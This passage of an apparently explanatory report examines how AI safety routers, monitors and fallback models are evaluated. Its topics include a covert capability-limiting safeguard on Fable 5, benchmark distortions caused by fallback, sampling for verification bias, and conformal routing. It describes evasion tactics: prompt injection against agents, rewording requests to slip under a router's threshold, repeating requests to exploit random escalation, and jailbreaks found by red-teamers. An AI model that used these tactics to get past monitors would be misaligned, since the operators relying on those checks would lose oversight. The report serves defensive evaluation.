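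Putting the same monitor on both routes does not protect them equally. GPT-4o's route would let through 2.1% of these prompts and Mixtral's 15.2%, because Mixtral refuses far fewer of them on its own. To bring Mixtral's route down to 2.1%, its monitor would have to catch about 97% of harmful answers. A minimum standard should therefore limit the harm that gets through on each route, not just require a monitor on each.

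Bhatti and Vaddina offer some evidence that safeguards matter more than the choice of model. They examined attacks in which a web page or file contains malicious instructions for an agent. GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of cases without a defence and in 6.8% with the strongest defence. They conclude that a router should choose among combinations of model and defence. These attacks differ from harmful requests by users, so the size of the effect may be different for those requests.

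### Checking again after the reply

A router chooses a route before the model replies, when a disguised request may show little sign of harm. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends routing partly by how severe a failure would be and allowing escalation after the model has written its answer. A check at that point can examine the answer itself, which may be plainly harmful even if the request looked innocent. The check works the same way whether the router erred by accident or because someone manipulated it.

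The check must not depend on the router's score, or it will repeat the router's error. It must also be able to withhold the reply or send the request to another model. With streaming, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the check finishes, so the operator has to run the check as the model writes or delay the text.

### Escalating at random

An operator can also send a small random share of requests to the strongest check, whatever the router's score. The wording of a request cannot affect whether it is selected. If the operator escalates 1% of requests at random and the check recognises 90% of the harmful ones, a harmful request that the router missed has only a 0.9% chance of being caught. However, someone who sends 100 such requests has about a 60% chance of being caught at least once.

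Randomness can also help an attacker. Kramár and colleagues warned about this in systems that choose at random between two sets of thresholds. If a request fails under the stricter set, the attacker can repeat it until the looser one applies. Random escalation avoids this problem if it only adds checks to those the normal rule requires. But if random escalation catches a request, the attacker can still repeat it and will probably succeed the next time, unless the operator then sends all later requests from that account to the stronger check.

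## Can users and outside testers tell which route a request took?

When a classifier flags a request in Claude's apps, Anthropic normally tells the user that a different model has answered. In June 2026, one of Fable 5's safeguards briefly weakened the model's help on certain requests instead, and neither the apps nor the API showed which requests it had affected.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

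When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it included a safeguard for frontier language model development, separate from the model's classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. The safeguard covered areas including the design of AI chips and of systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable precautions.

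The day after the release, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with each major model. According to the card, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Instead of falling back to a different model, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt or adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

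Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but not when it applied. Its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* listed refusal codes for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none for AI development.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June, after an outcry. Maxwell Zeff broke the story in Wired, and Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's statement to the magazine, in which Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would give a reason for refusals. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models records the change on the same day.

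Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. But according to the original system card, Fable 5 itself answered, with its abilities reduced. In that case, a label naming Fable 5 as the model would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone detect the safeguard.

### Is a hidden safeguard ever better?

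Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, since each notice confirms that a particular wording triggered it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time.

Hidden safeguards are harder to detect by probing than visible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden safeguard cut Fable 5's success on some kind of programming task from 80% to 60%. A tester would need to run about 80 tasks with the safeguard and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, whereas one request is enough to detect a visible safeguard.

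But honest researchers face the same difficulty. If a researcher asked Fable 5 to implement a new training method and the method performed badly, they couldn't tell whether the idea was poor or the safeguard had made the code worse. They might abandon a good idea or publish a misleading comparison. According to the system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user would naturally blame on the model.

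Hiding a safeguard also hides its false alarms, because a user whose harmless request triggers it gets a subtly worse answer and no notice to dispute. Anthropic would therefore have had less chance to learn of these mistakes, and outsiders could not have checked its claim that false alarms were few. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could also have suspected the safeguard, even when it had played no part.

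Mowshowitz and Willison both objected to Anthropic concealing its restriction on building frontier models with Fable 5, but they disagree about the restriction itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the hidden version a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

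### Two ways to score a refused question

Visible fallback also made Fable 5 hard to measure. Suppose a tester asks it 100 questions, the classifiers flag ten, and Opus 4.8 answers those ten. If the tester counts Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score, the score measures what a customer with fallback turned on would get. If the tester counts the ten as failures, the score measures how much of the test Fable 5 completes by itself, which is also what a developer gets from the API without turning on fallback.

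Neither score measures the underlying model's ability. Outsiders would have needed Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to measure that, and Anthropic offered it only to a few vetted partners.

Vals AI, a company that runs model benchmarks, has scored the Fable models both ways:

| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
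| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused, and lists the test among those that fallback affected most. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives a score of 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, and reports that this way of counting moved the model from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the test. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5's lower score therefore results from its classifiers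 and has little to do with its knowledge of science.

The Vals Index, an overall score, hardly changed, because few of its tasks set off the classifiers. A customer who looked only at the index could not have known what would happen to questions about chemistry or biology.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports that a weaker model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. The two scores imply that 32 of those 195 succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the 67 that Fable 5.1 did alone (42%). The flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with, so fallback may not account for the whole 26-point difference.

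Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, included fallback answers in Fable 5's scores. It ranked the model first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9 and fallback on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback on 9% of questions, and Opus 4.8 came second, more than seven points behind. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the flagged questions, which it answered for Fable 5, as on the rest, it contributed around four points, and Fable 5 would still have led without them. But if Opus 4.8 got every flagged question right, Fable 5's own answers would have earned only 44%, and it might have fallen slightly behind Opus 4.8.

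The share of work that falls back depends heavily on the subject. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which tests professional work. The share also depends on the unit being counted. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The earlier 8% figure, from June, was a share of tasks, and a task can count as a fallback when the weaker model wrote only part of it, so the two figures don't show that fallback halved.

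### Comparing the same model with and without fallback

Running the same tasks on each configuration measures the effect better. Anthropic did this with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of its trials, Fable 5 set off a safeguard and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

If the flagged trials had been typical, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in a fifth of all trials should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. It fell by 3.7. One possible reason is that Mythos 5 had an unusually large advantage on the flagged tasks. Another is that changing models partway through a task itself lowers performance. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since each score is based on only 445 trials of 89 tasks.

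Outsiders can make a similar comparison without Mythos 5. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) ran identical prompts through Fable 5 alone, Fable 5 with fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 4.8 scored 0.74 and Fable 5 with fallback scored 0.92. Replacing the refusals in the Fable 5-only run with Opus 4.8's answers gave a score of 0.91, a difference of one task in 120. For short questions like these, a tester can run the two models separately and see what each contributes. The method doesn't work for every test. Opus 5's classifier refused all 27 puzzles the researchers tried, so they couldn't measure that model.

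Merging works less well for agents because a classifier can flag a task after the stronger model has done much of the work. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the analysis had begun. The median run that stopped partway had already produced about 1,900 tokens and executed four commands. If a weaker model then finishes the job, the result can't be attributed to either model alone.

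*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun and 309 co-authors, 2026), which was designed to test agents on long tasks with economic value, shows how confusing the results can be. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5's safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The composite score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

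These figures are inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were affected, the composite should be about 21.0%, and a composite of 22.0% would mean that Opus 4.8 took over in only about 15% of them. The article may be combining figures from different sets of tasks. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more useful. That model passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, almost the same as its overall pass rate, so those tasks were probably not much easier than the rest.

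A score can also become outdated when the safeguards change under the same model name. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with added safeguards, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that the model's score for diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on a benchmark of office-style agent work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A customer relying on a June benchmark would have been badly misled about the model's ability to diagnose faults.

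### What a reply records

Anthropic's products leave several kinds of trace when a classifier acts.

| Trace | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in Claude's apps | Which model answered instead | Which passage set off the classifier |
| Refusal code in the API | That the request ended in a refusal, and usually the category | Whether the model could have done the task |
| Model field in the API | Which model produced the returned message | Any change to that model's prompt or activations |
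| Fallback marker in the API | Where one model's text ends and the next begins | Later requests that go straight to the weaker model |
| Usage record in the API | Every model that attempted the request | Why the classifier flagged it |
| Log event in Claude Code | That a switch took place | Nothing appears in the answer itself |

Testers can misread these traces, such as the model field. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) examined 1,945 refused items and found the model field named Fable 5 every time. The field was correct. The API falls back to another model only when the developer asks for it, so no other model had answered. The researchers had expected to see Opus 4.8 because Anthropic's release material described flagged requests as falling back.

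In the same study, without fallback turned on, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 items on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, and its accuracy was 0.36%. Opus 4.8 and two older models scored between 20.9% and 27.7%. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have made one of the strongest models available look almost unable to diagnose rare diseases.

Streaming can lead to the opposite mistake, where a program credits Fable 5 with text that Opus 4.8 wrote. If the classifier flags a reply partway through, the opening message has already named Fable 5, and a program that saves only that label will be wrong. Anthropic tells developers to read the answering model from the fallback marker and the final usage record. Later requests that go directly to the weaker model carry no fallback marker, because no model declined them, so a tester who counts markers will undercount the rerouted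 requests. The model field and the usage record still show which model answered.

Claude Code logs the switch as a separate event, and evaluators had to search the logs to separate Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how the institute's testing software, Inspect, now does much of this automatically. Inspect records the model the tester requested, the model that answered, and the number of fallbacks in each task. It can also be set to stop with an error when a model refuses. Without that setting, a refused task typically scores zero, which the institute calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure".

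### Checking the text instead of the label

All of these traces come from the company that runs the dispatcher. A user who doesn't trust the labels can look for signs in the responses that a different model wrote them. Researchers have developed such tests mainly to catch sellers who advertise an expensive model but secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one.

*API-TAIL* (2026) notes that nobody can detect this kind of partial substitution from a single reply. Its test looks for replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. On 26 honest services offering two open models, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a seller replaced 10% of replies, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes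 IRIS, a method that also estimates the share of replies replaced if the auditor already has samples from the substitute.

These methods assume the seller doesn't recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if the auditor's questions follow an unusual pattern, a dishonest seller could detect them and send only those to the advertised model.

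Safety fallback is harder to detect in this way because it is concentrated in certain kinds of request. An auditor who sent thousands of ordinary questions might never set off a classifier for virology, and so find no substitution. The hidden Fable 5 safeguard would have been even harder to detect because it changed how Fable 5 itself behaved on a narrow set of requests, so there was no second model whose style an auditor could learn to recognise.

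### The request that nobody flagged

If someone gets a dangerous answer because the classifier failed to flag the question, the record is exactly the same as for a harmless question. The model field names Fable 5, and there is no refusal code, fallback marker or log event.

Outsiders can still find some misses by sending requests that the published policy says should fall back. If a tester sent 1,000 such requests and Fable 5 answered 30, the safeguards would have missed 3% of them. The result would depend on how the tester interpreted the policy, and borderline requests are difficult to classify because Anthropic doesn't publish exactly where the line is.

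The replies wouldn't show which stage of a cascade had missed a request either, since only the operator has the scores.

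## How can the dispatcher be tested separately from the models behind it?

The operator has the dispatcher's scores and can change where requests go, so it can find out how many failures come from the dispatcher and how many from the models and monitors behind it. Before testing, it has to decide what counts as a correct route.

### Two meanings of a correct route

A route can be correct because the operator's policy prescribes it, or because it gives the best outcome with the operator's current models. Suppose the chat service in the shed example requires every request about toxic gases to go to the monitor. The dispatcher follows this policy when it sends a request there, but that does no good if the monitor wrongly labels the request harmless. Sending a request straight to the large model breaks the policy, even if the model refuses and nobody is harmed.

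LiteLLM, a software gateway that connects applications to many companies' models, warns its users that a dispatcher may match every label a person has assigned, such as "simple" or "complex", and still choose models that answer badly. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, the gateway's router scored prompts for complexity and sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, which gave a good enough answer to only half of the chat prompts. The same model was good enough for 90% of reasoning problems with checkable answers. The average complexity score was the same, to three decimal places, for prompts the cheapest model could handle and prompts it couldn't.

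An operator needs both definitions. The best outcome is more useful for tuning a dispatcher, but it changes whenever the operator replaces a model. It also doesn't count the dispatcher's choice as an error when every route would have failed. The policy stays the same until someone rewrites it, so it is easier to audit against, but following it may achieve little. LiteLLM advises users to fix their labels and marking scheme before comparing dispatchers, and to report disagreement with the labels separately from answer accuracy.

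### Running every input down every route

Suppose the operator of the chat service has 1,000 harmful test prompts, and its policy is to send all of them to the monitor. The most informative test runs each prompt down both routes, whichever one the dispatcher would have chosen. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Result of running both routes | Prompts | Dispatcher chose the monitor | Dispatcher skipped the monitor |
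|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful answer on either route | 800 | 570 | 230 |
| Harmful answer only without the monitor | 170 | 110 | 60 |
| Harmful answer on both routes | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

The system as built gives 90 harmful answers: the 60 in the second row that skipped the monitor, and all 30 in the third. The dispatcher misrouted 300 prompts by the policy's standard, but it made 60 mistakes that affected the outcome.

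The operator can now work out which part to fix. A perfect dispatcher would prevent 60 of the 90 harmful answers, while a perfect monitor would prevent only 20 because the other 70 never reach it. An operator who knew only that the system handled 91% of the prompts safely could spend months improving the wrong part.

Testing the dispatcher and the models behind it on different prompts would give a less accurate answer. The dispatcher skips the monitor for 30% of all prompts, and 170 prompts get a harmful answer only if the monitor is skipped. If the dispatcher were equally likely to skip the monitor for those 170, its mistakes would cause 51 harmful answers. The real figure is 60, because prompts that get past the model's refusals are also slightly more likely to get past the dispatcher, and a good disguise could help with both.

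The operator should do the same with harmless requests, measuring needless refusals, delay and computing time. For agents, it has to run each route in a separate copy of the environment, since an agent that deletes a file on one route would otherwise change the task on the next.

### Forcing a route

Running every prompt down every route takes a lot of compute if there are many routes. The operator can instead fix the dispatcher's output so that every prompt takes the same route. In the example, sending all 1,000 prompts straight to the large model would give 200 harmful answers, which measures how well the model refuses by itself. Sending them all through the monitor would give 30, which measures the model and monitor together without the dispatcher's mistakes.

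For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute turned off the cybersecurity safeguards and had the models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded. The institute says the results don't reflect how the models perform in public, where the safeguards are on. The test gives someone assessing a dispatcher an idea of how much damage a missed request could do, but not how often the dispatcher would miss one.

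A tester can also force inputs into a later safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes 19 red-teamers with biology doctorates who spent about 380 hours attacking the model through its API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a biological weapon. OpenAI says its generation monitor would have blocked all three. OpenAI also reviewed 60 examples from a separate public contest and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

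These are good results for the monitor, but they carry over to real use only if the topic classifier in front of it would have escalated the same conversations. The operator has to test that separately. OpenAI reused both components from ChatGPT agent for GPT-5, so it did not retest them and republished the earlier recall figures. But the monitor reads the new model's output, and a new model may phrase a dangerous answer differently.

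### Replacing the dispatcher with an ideal one

Testers who run every prompt through every route can also calculate how an ideal dispatcher, like SafeRoute's ideal router, would perform. In the example, it would allow 30 harmful answers, the same number as sending every prompt to the monitor.

The calculation shows the most that better routing could achieve. If the ideal dispatcher hardly improves on the real one, the operator should work on the safeguards instead.

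However, random variation can make the ideal dispatcher look better than it is. A language model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Suppose two routes are equally good, and each handles any given prompt safely 90% of the time, at random. If the tester runs each route once and credits the ideal dispatcher with the better result, it will appear safe 99% of the time. No dispatcher could achieve this, because the routes don't differ in any way it could learn. The tester can avoid this problem by running each route several times, using some of the runs to choose the better route and the others to score that choice.

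### Running it in shadow

Test prompts may not resemble what people send. In a shadow test, like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran on Anthropic's cascade, the dispatcher scores live traffic but its decisions have no effect.

LiteLLM offers shadow tests that compare several configurations on the same sample of requests. Using the same sample matters because traffic varies. If one configuration ran on Monday and another on Saturday, the second might escalate less only because fewer people were at work.

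A shadow test reliably measures load, delay and cost, but not recall, because live requests aren't labelled. Reviewers can compare two dispatchers with little effort by reading only the requests on which the two disagree, but they will never find a harmful request that both pass this way. A shadow test also can't capture how users react to the dispatcher's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. Someone refused by a live system might reword the request ten times, and none of those attempts would appear in the shadow test.

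### A perfect score with a weak layer behind it

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much testers can learn from a forced configuration. Before OpenAI released the model on 17 November, SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, received several variants that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio had the variants try to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders.

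| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, early variant | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| "Railfree" | 0% |

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, "railfree" means that a model has neither external guardrails nor any learned tendency to refuse.

Variants with production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment, but in the early variant the classifiers were responsible for nearly all the refusals. A tester with access only to the variants with production safeguards would have missed this. Previous models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in this test even with the classifiers off. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and on 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request without the classifiers.

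Some of the early variant's help was less dangerous than it appears in the table, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one before continuing. SecureBio points out that a user could still apply such help to a harmful sequence.

The weak layer was the model's own refusals, not a dispatcher, but those refusals may be all that remains when a dispatcher makes a mistake. If a dispatcher had failed to escalate 20 requests like the ones in the test, the early variant would probably have helped with nearly all of them, and the updated one with none. SecureBio gives two other reasons to want both layers: attackers may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

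The assessment shows less about how well OpenAI's classifiers divide the work, since SecureBio's variants had the biology classifiers either all on or all off. If GPT-6.2 Astra has a topic classifier in front of a reasoning monitor, as GPT-5 did, the topic classifier must have escalated all these requests, because the blocks came from the classifiers. But the test measures whether an agent can carry out a task, so its requests presumably don't disguise their subject.

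Testing the dispatcher properly would take one more configuration, a railfree model with the classifiers on. A model that refuses can hide the dispatcher's mistakes, because a harmful request that skips the monitor is still refused and looks like a success. A railfree model would give a harmful answer each time, so the tester could count these mistakes.

### Results go out of date

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts, which experts had sorted by risk. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless and borderline questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%.

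Outsiders can separate some of the layers without the operator's help, because a classifier's block looks different from a refusal that the model writes. This is how SecureBio could tell that the companies had changed their classifiers and not the models. When it retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%, and nearly all of them were now blocks by a classifier. Outsiders still can't tell which of several classifiers made the decision. Because classifiers can change between tests, a figure for a dispatcher is of little use without a date and a version.

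### Verification bias

An operator can't measure a live dispatcher's recall by checking what share of confirmed harmful requests the dispatcher escalated. That share will be close to 100% however bad the dispatcher is, because reviewers confirm harm almost only in requests that it escalated.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, and the statisticians Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Because a biopsy is invasive, doctors usually do one only when a cheaper test looks abnormal. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Begg and Greenes reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them.

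Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. The correction assumes that the other nine tenths had cancer at the same rate, which gives 50 missed cancers instead of five. The scan's corrected recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

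For a dispatcher, the corrected formula is

*recall* = *H* / (*H* + *N* × *m*)

where *H* is the number of harmful requests among those escalated, *N* is the size of the unescalated pool, and *m* is the share of that pool that is harmful. The operator can estimate *m* only by checking some of the pool. It has to choose them at random, because the correction fails if whatever led someone to check a request is also related to harm. User complaints and news reports don't qualify.

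Cronin and Vickers show that the correction also becomes very unstable when the check finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a recall of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. An operator faces the same problem with a good dispatcher, because it also misses few requests.

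### Sampling what the dispatcher passed

Lawyers routinely test a similar sorting step. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search a million documents for those relevant to the case. Software picks out the likely ones, and the lawyers set the rest aside. They then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. They call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion".

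Suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 exchanges. The dispatcher escalates 55,000, and reviewers confirm that 500 of those are harmful. The operator then checks a random sample of 3,000 from the other 945,000 and finds nothing harmful.

Finding no harmful exchanges in the sample is weak evidence that the dispatcher catches most of them. If a share *m* of the pool is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful exchange is (1 − *m*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. With a sample of 3,000, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that at most 0.1% of the pool is harmful. That could still be 945 of the 945,000 exchanges, so the dispatcher may have caught only 500 of 1,445 harmful exchanges, a recall of 35%.

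| Random sample, none harmful | Misses it still allows | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 945 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 284 | 64% |
| 30,000 | 95 | 84% |
| 108,000 | 26 | 95% |

The same sample would satisfy a lawyer, because if 50,000 of the 55,000 selected documents were relevant, missing another 945 relevant ones would still leave recall at 98%. The method works much less well for dispatchers because harmful requests are rare.

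Even the largest sample in the table, 108,000 exchanges, would probably not be clean if the dispatcher's recall were exactly 95%. The dispatcher would miss about 26 harmful exchanges, and the sample would be expected to contain three of them. For an even chance of a sample with no missed exchanges, the dispatcher would need a recall of nearly 99%, missing only about six. In a sample of 3,000, finding one harmful exchange would lower the best estimate of recall from 100% to 61%.

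The five reviewers in the earlier example, who together read 200 conversations a day, would need 540 days to read 108,000. They would also see the private conversations of many harmless people.

The operator could have its strongest monitor read the sample first and show people only what it flags. If it wrongly flagged one exchange in a thousand, people would have about 108 to read. But if the monitor recognised only 80% of harmful exchanges, the operator would need a clean sample of 135,000 to support the same conclusion. Using the monitor this way also introduces a form of what *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls differential verification bias, which can arise when researchers check one group by a different standard from the other. Here people would judge the escalated exchanges, while a model would judge most of the rest. The bias is worst if the same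 disguises fool both the monitor and the dispatcher.

An operator can also save work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses seem likely. Suppose it takes 2,000 of its 3,000 samples from the 45,000 unescalated exchanges with the highest scores, and 1,000 from the remaining 900,000. If all the samples are clean, the first group could contain at most about 68 misses, but the second could contain 2,700. This helps the operator find misses to learn from, but it gives a worse guarantee than plain random sampling because it checks few of the exchanges that the dispatcher wrongly scored far below the threshold.

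The easiest way to test the dispatcher is to send it prompts already known to be harmful. If it escalates 700 of 1,000, its recall on those prompts is 70%, give or take three percentage points. But testers choose these prompts, and real attackers may write very different ones. An operator can also run a random audit to look for kinds of request the testers didn't think of.

### A router with a statistical guarantee

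The same arithmetic can be used to set a dispatcher's threshold. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a student workshop paper, describe a router that sends easy questions to a cheap model and limits how often this does damage. The guarantee is

Pr(*V* > α) ≤ δ

where *V* is the share of the questions sent to the cheap model that it gets wrong and the expensive model would have got right. The operator chooses the limit α and the acceptable risk δ of exceeding it. With α at 30% and δ at 10%, the method should produce a threshold that breaks the 30% limit no more than one time in ten.

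It works in four steps:

1. Run both models on questions with known answers, and label a question "unsafe" if only the expensive model gets it right.
2. Train a simple classifier, called the gate, to predict from the text of a question how likely it is to be safe.
3. Take questions that the gate hasn't seen. For each possible threshold, count how many it would send to the cheap model and how many of those are unsafe, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the unsafe share.
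4. Use the lowest threshold whose upper limit is no more than α.

Suppose the maximum allowed unsafe rate is 30%, and one threshold sends 400 of the unseen questions to the cheap model, of which 104 (26%) are unsafe. The upper limit on the true rate is about 29%, so the threshold is acceptable. A lower threshold sends 600, of which 174 (29%) are unsafe. An operator who looked only at the observed rate would accept this threshold too, but the method rejects it because the upper limit is above 30%.

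Uddin and Bauer tested the method with Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one, which cost 24.5 times as much per question. They set α at 30% for school mathematics and 20% for general knowledge.

| Threshold | Mathematics: sent to Mixtral | Mathematics: unsafe | Knowledge: sent to Mixtral | Knowledge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal method | 36.7% | 28.0% | 90.3% | 19.1% |
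| Tuned on the observed rate | 59.6% | 31.7% | 92.6% | 19.6% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 35.4% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The conformal method stayed within both limits and saved 35% of the cost on mathematics and 87% on knowledge. Ordinary tuning broke the limit on mathematics, which Uddin and Bauer consider the key finding, but the evidence is thin. The tuned threshold sent about 670 of the roughly 1,100 mathematics test questions to Mixtral. It exceeded the limit by 1.7 points, and with so few questions, chance alone could easily move the unsafe share by two or three. The results also come from a single random split of the data.

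The gate was weak. Given one safe and one unsafe mathematics question, it scored the safe one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The guarantee still holds for a weak gate, but the method has to send more questions to the expensive model, or all of them if no threshold is acceptable.

The proof also has a small gap. Searching upwards for the lowest acceptable threshold is valid if raising the threshold never increases the unsafe share. In the experiments, this held for 99.3% of steps on mathematics and 99.8% on knowledge. Uddin and Bauer mention a stricter search that doesn't need this condition.

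In this paper, "safe" means that the cheap model's answer is acceptable because the expensive model would have done no better. The term does not refer to preventing harm. A question that both models get wrong counts as safe, much as SafeRoute's labels treat an attack that both guards miss.

An operator could apply the method to harm by redefining "unsafe" as "harmful, but skipped the monitor". The limit would then have to be far lower than 20%. In the example with a million exchanges, even a limit of 0.01% would allow about 95 misses in the unescalated pool and a recall of 84%. To certify that limit with 95% confidence, the operator would still need to label about 30,000 exchanges below the threshold and find none harmful.

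### Why the guarantee lapses

The guarantee assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, meaning that every ordering of the combined inputs is equally likely. This assumption stops holding when traffic changes, such as when students arrive at the start of term or the operator launches in a new country. The dispatcher then receives a different mix of requests, and the old limit no longer applies to them.

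An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by rewording a request until it scores on the side of the threshold they want, then reusing that wording. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, disguised requests got past Google's probe nearly five times as often as plain ones. A limit on misses that was correct for the plain requests would have been too low for the disguised ones by the same factor.

The guarantee can also hold on average while failing for a particular subject. If 1% of the questions sent to the cheap model were about virology and the model got them all wrong, the overall unsafe share would rise by at most one percentage point. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge this limit and suggest methods that adjust the threshold as traffic drifts. These methods need a steady supply of correct labels, but an operator gets few labels for requests that nobody checks.

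A random audit doesn't need exchangeability in the same way, because it samples the traffic that arrived, including any attacks. Its result is valid for that period even if the traffic was unusual, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the following month. An operator that collected 3,000 samples a day would need 36 days to reach 108,000, and would have to assume that neither the traffic nor the dispatcher changed during that time.

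### What a dispatcher report would contain

Companies usually describe routers by their overall results. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's router, which scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, succeeded ten percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost. A customer can use these two numbers to decide whether the router is worth the money, but can't tell from them whether the ten-point gap came from poor routing or weaker models, or how often the router underestimated a high-stakes request.

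A more useful report on a safety dispatcher would give the figures below. The examples reuse this section's invented numbers where possible.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Version, threshold and dates | Version 3, threshold 0.30, 1–30 November |
| Share of traffic on each route | 5.5% to the monitor, 94.5% past it |
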